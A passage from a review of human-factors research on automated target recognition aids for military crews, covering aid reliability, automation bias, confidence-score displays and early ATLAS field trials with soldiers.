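Reviews that pooled earlier experiments produced a rule of thumb that an aid helps if it is right more than about 70% of the time and does harm below that. Monfort (2017), in *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, tested whether this rule holds for finding and identifying vehicles. The break-even point depended on the kind of error, the distance to the target, whether people had to find a vehicle or name its type, and whether the outcome measured was accuracy, time or something else.

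One reason is that "70% reliable" can mean several things. The recogniser in the earlier base-rate example judged about 95% of the objects correctly and found 90% of the tanks, so it was well above 70% reliable by either measure. But about 85% of its marks were false, a larger share than in the worst version that Monfort and colleagues tested.

The value of an aid also depends on how many answers are possible. *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance with Enhanced APG-70 Synthetic Aperture Radar* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997) describes a 1990 experiment by Weisgerber and Savage in which people sorted ships in thermal images into seven classes. The aid suggested the right class 50%, 70% or 90% of the time, and people did better with it than without it at all three levels. A suggestion that is right half the time is useful if the seven classes are equally common, because a guess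 would be right only one time in seven. In a yes-or-no task with equal numbers of each answer, the same accuracy would be no better than guessing.

Even so, the lower limit for ships was uncertain. Kibbe and Weisgerber repeated the experiment in 1991 with only 2 to 8 seconds for each decision. The aids that were right 70% or 90% of the time again improved accuracy, but the improvement with the 50% aid was too small to rule out chance.

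Two radar experiments give another threshold, counted in false alarms per image. In the 1986 experiment by Jauer and colleagues, people picked the correct target 67% of the time on their own. With an aid that made three false alarms per image they still scored 67%, but they reached 90% with one false alarm and 93% with none. In Fulkerson's 1980 experiment, the aid always marked the true target, along with one, four or eight false ones. People clearly did better than unaided only with the version that had one false mark. They said more than four false marks distracted them, but they also found too few disconcerting.

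How much an aid helps also depends on how well the person would do without it. Advice that is right 70% of the time can help someone who would otherwise be right half the time, but is of little use to someone who would be right 95% of the time. In a 1991 experiment by Adams, again with thermal images of ships, an aid helped most when it was highly accurate and the images were badly distorted. An army therefore cannot set the same reliability requirement for clear and poor viewing conditions.

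The reliability levels in these experiments are realistic. According to Ratches and colleagues, the recognisers that the US Army tested in the early 1980s detected at most 70% of targets even in low clutter, and their labels were little better than random guesses. At an unfamiliar distance, Safdar and colleagues' modern recogniser made many errors of both kinds at once. Monfort and colleagues did not test that combination.

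### Targets without a mark

A mark can also lead people to neglect the rest of the picture. See and colleagues tested this with real radar images from a fighter aircraft. Twelve volunteers from an air base had to find a Scud missile launcher in each image. The launcher was always present, along with two other vehicles, one of them a truck chosen because it resembled the launcher. Each volunteer saw 180 images twice, once with four boxes drawn by a real detection program and once without boxes. They could choose any object, boxed or not.

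Overall, the boxes made no difference to accuracy. People found the launcher in 79% of the images with or without them, and they took about the same time. The result varied with what the boxes covered:

| Position of the four boxes | Launcher found | Average time when correct | Average confidence (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No boxes shown | 79% | 5.5 seconds | 4.1 |
| All on background | 71% | 8.3 seconds | 3.9 |
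| Launcher, similar truck and two on background | 80% | 5.0 seconds | 4.7 |
| All three vehicles and one on background | 88% | 4.2 seconds | 4.7 |

See and colleagues concluded that an aid whose marks are all wrong is worse than none. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table, because each row with boxes covers a different third of the images, while the row without boxes covers all of them. Images in which the program failed to find any vehicle may have been harder for people too. A fairer test would compare the same 60 images with and without boxes.

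In the overall results, which compare the same images with and without boxes, the boxes raised people's confidence without making them more accurate. At the most cluttered site, people found the launcher in 62% of the images with boxes and 63% without, but their average confidence was 3.8 with boxes and 3.1 without. See and colleagues count the extra confidence as a benefit because operators have to keep working in difficult conditions. For a decision to fire, it is a risk, because people felt surer of answers that were wrong about as often.

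De Maio and Becker (1994), in *Aided Targeting System Simulation Evaluation*, found more direct evidence that people neglect unmarked targets. Twelve US Army aviators who flew the Apache attack helicopter searched simulated thermal images and listed the vehicles they found. With one system, they steered the camera themselves. With the others, the camera swept the area automatically, and software marked possible targets using thermal images alone or combined with radar. The software found either 60% or 90% of the targets in each sweep, and the average number of false alarms ranged from 0.6 to 19.8.

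The aviators' final lists were very accurate with every system. They missed only 42 of 3,095 targets, so they corrected nearly all of the software's misses. But more than half of the targets they missed while using the software had never appeared on their screen, because the software had not marked them and the aviators had not opened the pictures that contained them.

Aviators were assigned an area of 270 square degrees, a measure of how much of the view the camera has to cover. In sample searches with the hand-steered camera, they covered between 150 and more than 400 square degrees. With the software, they looked at between 48 and slightly over 100, mostly around the main group of marked vehicles. They looked at less partly because checking the whole area on the display meant stepping through 92 separate pictures, which they found slow and monotonous. An easier way to view the whole scene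 might have prevented some of these misses.

Yeh and Wickens reported a similar effect in 2001, in an experiment with 16 military personnel. Cues helped participants find marked targets but drew their attention away from unmarked ones. Participants in Monfort and colleagues' experiment made up for missing icons, but they had no time limit and knew that the aid was often unreliable. A crew whose aid usually finds every target has less reason to keep searching.

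### Misuse and disuse

Researchers call it misuse when people rely on an aid too much and disuse when they rely on it too little. Suppose a gunner working alone is right 80% of the time. Following every suggestion from an aid that is right 60% of the time would be misuse, because it would lower the gunner's accuracy to 60%. Ignoring an aid that is right 90% of the time would be disuse, because following it would raise the gunner's accuracy to 90%.

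In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (2001), Dzindolet and colleagues showed 91 college students 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an Army post in Oklahoma, and asked whether each slide contained a camouflaged soldier. Some students worked alone, and others had an aid that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. Misuse was more common than disuse at every level of reliability, with average rates of 0.27 and 0.13.

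Misuse is difficult to count because someone who agrees with a wrong aid might have made the same mistake alone. Misuse can also have a higher rate than disuse but cause fewer errors. Suppose someone accepts 27% of an aid's wrong answers (misuse) and rejects 13% of its right ones (disuse). If the aid is right on 90 of 100 slides, this person makes about 3 errors through misuse and 12 through disuse. If it is right on only 60, they make about 11 through misuse and 8 through disuse. Warning people not to trust an aid could therefore increase their errors if the aid is good and reduce them if it is poor.

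*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* puts the break-even point, below which people would do better to ignore an aid, at about 75% reliability. It describes the same tendency towards misuse. People rely on an aid less as it gets worse, but they may still depend on it below that point.

### Telling friend from enemy

In the experiments described so far, people had to find an object or name its type. *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System* (Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson, 2017) also tested how well soldiers could tell friend from enemy. In a virtual environment, 28 soldiers searched for human figures by day and by night, with and without software that highlighted people. The software improved detection, especially at night, when the task was harder. Soldiers were also better at telling friend from enemy when a figure was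 highlighted.

In some conditions, the software was better at detecting enemies than friends, or the reverse, so a highlight was evidence of which side the figure was on. For example, if software highlights 90% of enemies and 60% of friends, and there are equal numbers of each, a highlighted figure has a 60% chance of being an enemy and a figure without a highlight has a 20% chance. A recogniser could easily have such a bias if most of its training images show enemy vehicles.

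The soldiers adjusted their decisions to the software's bias, but by less than they should have. Psychologists call this pattern "sluggish beta", after beta, the symbol for the amount of evidence a person requires before giving a particular answer. Reiner and colleagues suggest that telling soldiers about a known bias may help them identify targets.

*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* reports a live-ammunition experiment in which 12 military police soldiers decided whether to shoot at friendly and enemy targets while wearing goggles that let through different amounts of light. Their rifles carried a combat identification device, which helps soldiers tell friend from enemy. The device was right either 100% or 60% of the time. Both its reliability and the goggles affected how many friendly targets the soldiers shot at, and the effect of reliability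 depended on how well the soldiers could see. Neither had a statistically significant effect on the number of enemy targets they missed, although a moderate effect could easily go undetected with only 12 people. Using the device did not slow the soldiers enough to matter in practice.

This experiment came closest to testing the most important decision, because the soldiers had to choose whether to fire. But the device's errors were about whose side the target was on, and it did not recognise targets from thermal images.

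### How much time an aid saves

The largest reported benefit is a tenfold cut in search time, which Ratches cites from *Machine aided search*, a paper that Reago and Gercken presented at an Army conference in 1996. Ratches does not report how many people they tested, how difficult the scenes were or how often the aid was wrong, so the figure shows that a large saving is possible but not how often a crew could expect one.

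Such a saving can come from automating the camera, which accounted for much of the benefit in De Maio and Becker's simulation. The helicopter had to rise from behind cover to see the targets. It stayed exposed for an average of 258 seconds when the aviators steered the camera, but only 37 to 61 seconds with the automatic systems, because it could drop back behind cover after the camera's sweep while the aviator checked the pictures. A system that recorded the same sweep without marking anything could also have shortened the exposure.

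The time to finish the target list is a better measure of how much work the software saved. With the combined thermal and radar system, the aviators finished over 50 seconds (about 20%) sooner than with the hand-steered camera. The thermal-only system saved no time. It produced more false alarms, and although an aviator could reject each one quickly, together they used up the time saved elsewhere. When there were more than 18 marks, the aviators also had to find the rest in the slower picture-by-picture display.

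In experiments with smaller pictures, aids saved little or no time. See and colleagues' boxes made no overall difference to how long people took. In Kibbe and Weisgerber's ship experiment, the best aid saved about 0.3 seconds. In Entin and Entin's 1997 experiment, people could call up the aid's closest match and its confidence, and their decisions took about 25% longer with the aid. An aid can save a lot of time when a person would otherwise have to steer a camera across a wide area, but much less when the whole scene is already on the screen, and reading its advice also takes time.

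### Students, soldiers and thermal images

The main experiments differed in whom they tested and what the participants saw:

| Experiment | Participants | What they saw |
|---|---|---|
| Monfort and colleagues | 140 students and online workers | Computer-generated scenes in visible light |
| See and colleagues | 12 volunteers without operational radar experience | Real radar images |
| De Maio and Becker | 12 Apache aviators | Simulated thermal images |
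| Dzindolet and colleagues | 91 college students | Slides of real terrain |
| Reiner and colleagues | 28 soldiers | A virtual environment, by day and night |
| *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* | 12 military police soldiers | Live-fire targets through darkened goggles |

Of these six, only De Maio and Becker tested military personnel on thermal images. The warm vehicles in their images stood still and contrasted strongly with the ground, so the aviators could easily reject false alarms and find unmarked targets. De Maio and Becker expected an aid to be more useful when contrast was poor. But a poor image also makes the aid's errors harder to spot, as Monfort and colleagues found with distant tanks.

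Monfort and colleagues tested students and online workers, which limits their results. Someone earning three dollars or course credit may give up on a screen full of false icons sooner than a soldier would. The researchers accept this, but argue that even motivated soldiers lose concentration over long periods in which little happens, and sooner when the task is harder. Their scenes also had only one level of clutter, and nothing hid the tanks. They note that misses might do more harm than false alarms in a harder search, where people are less able to find unmarked targets on their own.

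The experiments therefore show more clearly how an aid's errors can mislead people than how often they would mislead a tank crew. An error rate that harmed performance with distant tanks on a computer screen is a warning for thermal sights, but it cannot serve directly as a requirement for one. Most of these experiments marked objects without showing confidence scores, so participants could not tell a detection that the software would have scored 0.95 from one it would have scored 0.55.

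## Experiments on telling people how sure the machine is

A display can show the gunner the software's uncertainty in several ways. It can give the aid's average reliability (for example, that its labels are right 80% of the time), attach a confidence score to each label, or draw the uncertainty, for example as a bar that grows and shrinks as the estimate changes. All of these can change what people do, but there is less evidence that they improve decisions. Knowing an aid's average reliability helps people rely on it about as much as they should. Confidence scores for individual labels help more when they are calibrated. Soldiers made about as many errors with a live picture of a simulated aid's uncertainty as with a plain box.

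### Measuring reliance by readiness to fire

What people say about an aid is a poor guide to how they use it. In Monfort and colleagues' experiment, two groups gave similar trust ratings although one missed far more tanks. Researchers therefore also measure reliance from the decisions people make.

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands ran such an experiment in 2009 with a simulated combat identification device. The device on the soldier's rifle sends a signal to the target and waits for a reply from a transponder on the target's helmet. A reply means the target is friendly. No reply could mean an enemy, or a friend without a working transponder, so the soldier has to decide how much to rely on it.

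They measured reliance as a shift in response bias, or beta (*β*), here the evidence a person needs before treating a target as an enemy. A standard formula for it is

ln *β* = (*z*(*F*)² − *z*(*H*)²) / 2

where *H* is the share of enemies the person fires at and *F* is the share of friends. The function *z* converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so it is 0 for 50%, 0.84 for 80% and −0.84 for 20%. A *β* of 1 is neutral, and a lower value means that the person fires on weaker evidence.

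Suppose half the targets are enemies, and a soldier without the device fires at 80% of enemies and 20% of friends. The z-scores of these two rates have equal squares, so *β* is 1. Now suppose 80% of the targets that send no reply are enemies. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the ideal *β* for these targets is the share of friends divided by the share of enemies, 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. When the soldier gets no reply, he fires at 90% of enemies and 35% of friends, which gives a *β* of 0.47. This is a little over half of the ideal shift on the logarithmic scale, so he relies on the device too little. If he fired at 98% of enemies and 64% of friends, *β* would be about 0.13, and he would be relying on it too much.

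The measure separates a soldier's readiness to fire from the ability to tell friends from enemies, which hardly changes in this example. But the ideal *β* depends on how bad each mistake is. If shooting a friend is four times as bad as letting an enemy go, the ideal *β* rises from 0.25 to 1, and the soldier with a *β* of 0.47 is relying on the device too much.

Wang and colleagues told some participants how reliable the device was and left others to work it out. Those who were told adjusted their response bias more appropriately.

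Experience alone may not teach people how reliable an aid is. In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), Wilson, Long and colleagues gave 22 Army drone operators a target identification aid in a flight simulator. The aid was 90% accurate for one group and 70% for the other. The researchers wanted this difference to produce high and low trust, but it did not reliably change how much the operators said they trusted the aid. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

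People can also make poor use of an aid even when they know how reliable it is. In an experiment reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), researchers told participants that an AI system had been right about 76% of the time. After seeing its answers, participants were right 49.8% of the time. If the system was as accurate on these questions as before, they could have reached about 76% by accepting every answer. The more confident participants were in their own first answer, the less likely they were to switch to the system's answer when it differed. Explanations of the system's answers raised participants' confidence but not their accuracy.

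### Describing an aid as well tested

An army might describe an aid in words, for example as fully tested. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how such descriptions affected 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. They practised on five images with feedback, then had 7 or 10 seconds for each of ten harder images. After most answers, an adviser suggested an answer, and participants could change theirs.

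The adviser was either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. The researchers described it either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" for these conditions, which they called high confidence, or as still in testing, which they called low confidence. Neither description was a score for a particular aircraft. The researchers also chose at random whether each suggestion was right, so the description did not indicate whether a suggestion was right.

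Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they could. Describing an AI adviser as well-tested rather than still in testing raised the rate by less than two percentage points. The description had more effect on people who were good at the task. Those who had identified all five practice aircraft changed their answers about 20% of the time for the well-tested AI and 16% for the one still in testing, while those who had done badly in practice changed theirs at about the same rate for both. The description therefore had the least effect on the people who most needed to know whether the adviser was any good. The same may be true of gunners who read thermal images poorly.

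Horowitz and Kahn studied automation bias, the tendency towards what earlier experiments called misuse. They found that people with a little knowledge of AI followed it most. The estimated chance of changing an answer was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. These figures count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so they measure willingness to take advice more directly than they measure bias.

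### Future officers and civilians

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey, all aged 25 or under, who had attended university. In the easier rounds, participants could check the advice against a guide to the aircraft's features. When the AI's advice in these rounds was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and civilians about 18%, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice results.

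The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as well tested as for one described as still in testing, while the description made almost no difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues consider the cadets' response a sign of well-calibrated trust. It would be sensible with a real aid, whose testing record is evidence of its accuracy, but it could not help in the experiment because both kinds of adviser were equally likely to be wrong.

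The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice, which is called algorithm aversion, in about 45% of the trials counted. This figure is doubtful. Kahn and colleagues describe the trials as cases in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, and count 1,592 for the civilians. But 702 people with five easier rounds each, and AI advice in about 45% of those rounds, would have received advice of any kind only about 1,580 times. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. Someone who was already right and kept the same answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

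The difference between cadets and civilians is more secure. The cadets followed wrong advice less, even though they probably had more opportunities to be misled. Wrong advice can only contradict people whose first answer was right, and the cadets had been right more often during practice (77% against 52%). The experiment cannot show that military training caused the difference, because the civilians came from nine countries and took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, whereas the cadets took part in 2025. Cadets have also not yet had to make such decisions in combat.

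### Following advice that was random

People defer much more when they have no way to check the answer. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments, one with 135 people in a laboratory and one with 423 online. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, and each image had a symbol marking either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember the symbol, say how confident they were, and later choose whether to fire a missile.

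Before participants made their final choice, a robot that had introduced itself as fallible agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision about whether to kill in 61.9% of cases in the first experiment and 66.7% in the second. In the first experiment, 72.1% of their initial identifications were right, but only 53.8% were right after the robot disagreed. In the second, accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. Participants almost never changed an answer when the robot agreed, so the drop in accuracy across all trials was roughly half as large.

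The robot's agreement also raised participants' confidence by about 16 percentage points, although its opinions were random and so provided no evidence. A gunner who fires because the software agrees with him may be making the same mistake if the agreement adds little evidence.

Participants who kept their first answer when the robot gave a different one had an average initial confidence of about 66%, compared with about 49% for those who changed their answer. Participants were also less willing to change an identification from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian.

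Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to resemble real targeting. Once the symbol had gone, participants could not use the image to check their answers, and they never learned whether earlier answers had been right. In the aircraft experiment, where people could check the easier images, far fewer followed wrong advice. Even if the AI had contradicted participants in only half of the rounds with wrong advice, the rates of following it would be about 17% for the cadets and 36% for the civilians. The tasks differ in other ways too, but the contrast suggests that a gunner who can read a thermal image is less likely to accept a wrong label than one who can't.

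People may not realise how much they defer to machines. *Robots in the moral loop* describes a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions. Many participants doubted that a computer could understand morality. None mentioned following it blindly, and those who agreed with it gave their own reasons. Holbrook and colleagues' participants also had reasons for following the robot, since those who rated it as more intelligent followed it more often.

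### Ways to draw uncertainty

A percentage beside the label is the simplest way to show a confidence score, but not everyone understands percentages well. *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) reviews the alternatives. Counts such as "8 out of 10" are easier for people who are uncomfortable with numbers. Even experts often misread error bars, the lines that show a range of likely values.

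Designers can also change the appearance of the box itself. People find blur a more intuitive sign of uncertainty than size or transparency. But a blurred or faint box is harder to see, and the objects the software is least sure about may be the ones the soldier most needs to examine. Putting a separate symbol next to the box avoids this problem but adds clutter.

In 2011, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson compared pie chart and mesh displays for a combat identification aid, with each display either integrated with the target information or separate from it. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* describes two ways to show the uncertainty of aided target recognition on a commander's digital map. One design uses a label, and the other uses a dot that shows more detail when the user moves the pointer over it. The dot keeps a crowded map readable, but a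 commander in a hurry may never look at the detail.

Software can also show uncertainty by displaying one possible value after another from the range it calculates as likely. The more the values jump around, the less certain the estimate is. People have estimated probabilities from these animations, called hypothetical outcome plots, more accurately than from error bars.

### Soldiers with a live threat estimate

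Gardony and colleagues tested displays modelled on such animations. They recruited 36 active-duty soldiers and analysed the results of 29, after excluding those who were unwell, drowsy or very inaccurate, or whose data were incomplete. In virtual reality, each soldier watched a camouflaged figure approach along a street from 50 or 75 metres away and decided whether it was a friend or an enemy. The correct camouflage pattern, friendly or enemy, made up 100%, 65% or 51% of the figure's camouflage, and the other pattern made up the rest. The soldier also had to watch nearby windows for a civilian.

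Each soldier did the task with three displays. One was a plain box around the figure. The others added a threat estimate above the box, from 0 for certainly friendly to 100 for certainly enemy, either as a bar or as a row of ten dots. An estimate of 75 filled three quarters of the bar, or eight of the dots. The estimate changed ten times a second, and became more accurate and steadier as the figure came closer. It came from a simulation, not a working recogniser. Unlike a score for the label "tank", it estimated whether the figure was friendly or enemy, which was what the soldier had to decide.

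The researchers expected the estimates to reduce errors, and the dots to work best. They found little evidence that the display affected the overall error rate. Distance and camouflage had a much larger effect. Soldiers misjudged 40% of the figures that started far away and 30% of those that started near. With the 51% mixture, they were wrong almost half the time.

The estimates did change which errors soldiers made when the camouflage was clear. With the plain box, soldiers were cautious about calling a figure an enemy, so those calls were wrong less often than calls of "friend". Gardony and colleagues attribute this to military training in avoiding friendly fire. The table gives their estimates for the plain box and the dots, for figures with unmixed camouflage:

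| Display | Starting distance | "Enemy" calls that were wrong | "Friend" calls that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain box | 50 metres | 10% | 34% |
| Ten dots | 50 metres | 5% | 28% |
| Plain box | 75 metres | 18% | 38% |
| Ten dots | 75 metres | 33% | 37% |

At 50 metres, the soldiers remained cautious with every display. At 75 metres, the difference between the two kinds of call disappeared with the dots and, according to the analysis, with the bar. Gardony and colleagues conclude that soldiers relied on their own eyes when they could see well and on the estimate when they couldn't.

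Relying more on an aid when one's own view is poor makes sense if the aid has better information. In this experiment, however, the estimate was also least accurate when the figure was far away. Soldiers took 3.3 seconds on average to answer, and a person walking briskly covers only about five metres in that time, so they were often using an early estimate. A real recogniser has the same weakness, because a distant vehicle is hard for both the gunner and the software to identify.

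The result suggests that such displays could cause friendly fire, but it does not prove it. The likely range for wrong "enemy" calls at 75 metres was 6% to 34% with the plain box and 20% to 47% with the dots, so the two ranges overlap considerably. A programming error also delayed the distant figures by about a second. This made the response times hard to interpret, so the researchers left them out of the analysis.

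The team's earlier experiment, *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022), used the same task without any confidence estimate. It compared a box, a soft glow around the figure and no aid, using data from 40 soldiers. The type of aid had minimal effect on their decisions or on how well they noticed the civilians in the windows. This is understandable, because the marks showed only where the figure was, not which side it was on. The soldiers liked the glow less.

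The 2022 results also show that the soldiers' trained caution depended on having a clear view. With clear camouflage, they more often mistook enemies for friends, as expected of cautious soldiers, but with mixed camouflage they more often mistook friends for enemies. A crew looking at a blurred thermal image may therefore lack this caution even without an aid.

### Whether a score for each label helps

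The main argument for showing scores is that without them a person has to treat every label alike. Suppose a gunner working alone is right 70% of the time, and an aid produces 100 labels, 50 with a score of 0.96 and 50 with a score of 0.54. If the scores are calibrated, 48 of the first group and 27 of the second are right. A gunner who knows only that the aid is right 75% of the time has one best simple policy, which is to accept every label and get 75 right. With the scores, he can accept the 50 high-scoring labels and judge the other 50 targets himself. If he is right on 70% of those too, he gets 48 + 35, or 83, right.

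*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a medical study by Tschandl and colleagues in which AI advice with confidence information led to more accurate diagnoses than advice without it. But in the paper's own question-answering experiment, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer.

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reviews similar results. Rechkemmer and Yin found in 2022 that a model's confidence scores had little effect on people's trust in it. Its stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed mattered more. In a 2020 experiment, showing scores brought people's trust closer to the model's reliability, but this was not enough to improve the decisions that people and the model made together. People may be right to distrust a label and still have no better answer of their own. In the example above, the scores would be useless if the gunner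 were right only 54% of the time on the low-scoring labels.

Displaying uncertainty may also make people less confident without making them more accurate. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), people who planned hospital shifts were less confident when a forecast included its uncertainty, but their confidence was not significantly related to how well they did the task. Lower confidence could help a gunner if it made him look again before firing, but it could also delay him when the label was right.

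### When the score is wrong

The argument against scores is that a badly calibrated score encourages people to follow wrong labels. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* with 126 people who had to say which of three cities a photograph showed. Participants answered, saw an AI's suggestion with a percentage confidence score, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups, but its average score was 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in the third.

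| Average score | Suggestions adopted | Gain in accuracy over first answers |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 percentage points |
| 70% (calibrated on average) | 57% | 11.9 percentage points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 percentage points |

People with the overconfident AI accepted more wrong suggestions, and people with the underconfident one rejected more right ones. Both groups gained less than the group with the calibrated score. Only 26% of the people with the overconfident AI noticed that its scores were too high, and as a group they trusted it about as much as people with the calibrated AI trusted theirs.

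Li and colleagues' experiment shows that an error of only 10 percentage points in confidence scores can matter. The gap was much larger in the case Major General Simpson described, where the program's confidence was 90% and its accuracy about 25%. The effect of so large a gap can't be estimated by scaling up the experiment's results in proportion, because people might notice it sooner.

Warning people about inaccurate confidence scores did not significantly improve their final results. In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI's scores were too high or too low, and gave them feedback on practice tasks. About three quarters then recognised the problem. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions from the overconfident AI, but they also lost trust in its answers, which were still right 70% of the time, and rejected more of the correct ones.

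An inflated confidence score can help people who underuse good advice. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* describes an experiment in which showing an AI as more confident than it was improved people's accuracy. Inflated scores might also have helped the participants who reached only about 50% accuracy with a 76% accurate system. But designers who inflate a score have to know that people are underusing the aid and that its labels are good. In decisions to fire, inflated scores would lead to more wrong shots whenever the labels were bad.

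Li and colleagues did not test a group that saw the suggestions without scores, so their results show that a calibrated score is better than a miscalibrated one, but not whether a miscalibrated score is worse than none. That depends on what people would do without a score. Suppose the gunner in the earlier example moves to a new region, where only half of the aid's 100 labels are right. The software gives 90 labels a score of 0.96, although only 45 of them are right, and gives the other 10 a score of 0.54. If he follows the scores as before, he gets 45 + 7, or 52, right. Without scores, he would get 50 right if he accepted every label, and 70 right if he ignored the aid because the place was unfamiliar.

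A wrong confidence score harms a gunner who would otherwise have become suspicious, but does no extra harm to one who would have accepted everything anyway. Most of Li and colleagues' participants did not notice that the scores were wrong, so the risk is greatest where conditions have changed but the display still looks normal.

### Learning to correct the scores

People can learn to correct biased scores if they find out quickly which labels were wrong. In *Learning to Trust* by Li and Steyvers (2026), 200 people watched coloured dots for one second, saw an AI's judgement of which colour was most common, along with its confidence score, and said whether the AI was right. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so only the score could help them decide. The AI was right half the time in every group, and participants learned the correct answer after each of 50 trials.

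People shown scores that were too high accepted 62% of the AI's wrong answers in the first ten trials but only 19% in the last ten, and their accuracy rose from 55% to 87%. People shown scores that were too low improved from 62% to 88%, about as much as people shown ordinary scores. The exception was a group for whom high scores meant that the AI was probably wrong. Its accuracy reached only 69%, and 44% of its members never learned to use the scores well.

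Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple model. If *c* is the score on the display and *v* is the probability that the person believes, then

ln(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × ln(*c* / (1 − *c*)).

Here *b* is the person's general trust in the AI, and *w* is how strongly they respond to differences in its scores. Someone who took every score at face value would have a *b* of 0 and a *w* of 1. The researchers estimated that new participants had an average *b* of 0.60 and *w* of 0.69. A person with these values treats a score of 0.5 as about 0.65 and a score of 0.8 as about 0.83, so they trust middling scores too much at first.

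After each trial, the model changes *b* and *w* in proportion to the difference between the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) and *v*. The size of the change also depends on the person's learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.18 for both *b* and *w*, one wrong answer with a score of 0.8 would lower *b* to 0.45 and *w* to 0.48. The person would then treat the next score of 0.8 as about 0.75. After a few more errors, they would discount such scores heavily.

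The experiment made this learning easier than it would be in a vehicle. The scores separated right answers from wrong ones so well that a perfect observer could have judged 97% of them correctly. Participants also had no view of their own to defend. Most importantly, they found out at once whether the machine was right. A gunner may never find out what a distant hot patch was, whether or not he fires at it. If he learns that the scores are too high at dawn, he may also distrust them at noon, when they could be too low.

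Crews could get this kind of feedback in training, using recorded thermal images of known vehicles and the score their own recogniser gives each image. Fifty images take only a few minutes. The recordings would have to include poor weather, long distances and vehicles missing from the target library, because a crew that practised only on familiar images would learn to trust a high score even in cases where it is much less reliable.

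## Field trials and exercises with soldiers

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers decided how often the aid would be wrong. In field trials, soldiers or pilots use a working recogniser outdoors, and researchers do not set its error rate. The US armed forces have run such trials since at least 1993. Public accounts describe the displays and report what soldiers thought of them, but give few error rates. No known trial has compared soldiers who saw a confidence score with soldiers who did not.

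### How ATLAS works

The Army's best-known project is the Advanced Targeting and Lethality Aided System (ATLAS), which finds possible targets for the crew of an armoured vehicle and aims the gun at the one they choose. The C5ISR Center, the Army's research centre for sensors and communications, developed it with the Armaments Center.

The Army showed a prototype to reporters at Aberdeen Proving Ground, Maryland, in October 2020. A reporter from Breaking Defense sat at a touchscreen that showed black-and-white infrared video of the firing range. The software had picked out dummy soldiers and vehicles and a real pickup truck as targets, and it displayed close-ups of them down the left edge of the screen. When he tapped a close-up, an unmanned turret 20 yards away turned to aim its 50 mm cannon at that target. The system also chose the ammunition, a burst of exploding shells for infantry or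 a single armour-piercing round for a vehicle.

According to the defence news site C4ISRNET, the video came from a mid-wave infrared sensor that rotated continuously on top of the turret. Once the gun was on target, the operator could fire, change the settings or reject the target. In an M1 Abrams tank, by contrast, the commander searches for targets and turns the turret towards one. The gunner then centres it in the sight, selects the weapon and ammunition, measures the range with a laser and fires.

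The engineers wanted the crew to check the software's work at several points. In Breaking Defense's *ATLAS* (2019), they describe a list of "objects of interest" that the crew could add to, delete from or switch off. The gunner would make the final check through the gun's sight, the most detailed sensor on the vehicle. The software might report a person who seemed to be carrying a weapon, but the soldier would judge whether that person was hostile. To fire, the soldier had to press a palm switch that the software could not operate.

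Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, objected that the Army could easily remove the approval step later. He also thought people should search for targets themselves instead of waiting for the machine to suggest them, because they understand the situation better. He gave the example of a truck stop crowded with moving vehicles and people.

### What the first soldiers tested

Forty-four soldiers tried ATLAS between August and the demonstration, and none fired live ammunition with it. The Army wanted their opinions of the interface and did not consider the sessions a formal test.

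Most of these soldiers used a virtual-reality copy of the gunner's station. It had the same touchscreen and controls as the prototype but, according to C4ISRNET, did not run the recogniser. The testers placed the targets and decided how well the simulated aid performed, and they sometimes made its data less accurate to see how soldiers coped. They measured the soldiers' performance and asked for their opinions, but the public accounts give no results. The tests with the 44 soldiers therefore provide evidence about the touchscreen but almost none about the recogniser's reliability.

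The sessions revealed a problem that a test on recorded images would have missed. *Army researchers, Soldiers test new sensor capabilities* (Snyder, 2021) reports that soldiers easily lost track of where they had been searching after they tapped a close-up, which moved their view to that target. A soldier who loses track may leave part of the scene unsearched, as the Apache aviators did in De Maio and Becker's simulation. The engineers added a function that returned the view to its earlier position, and other soldiers tried it in 2021.

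### Three engagements in the time of one

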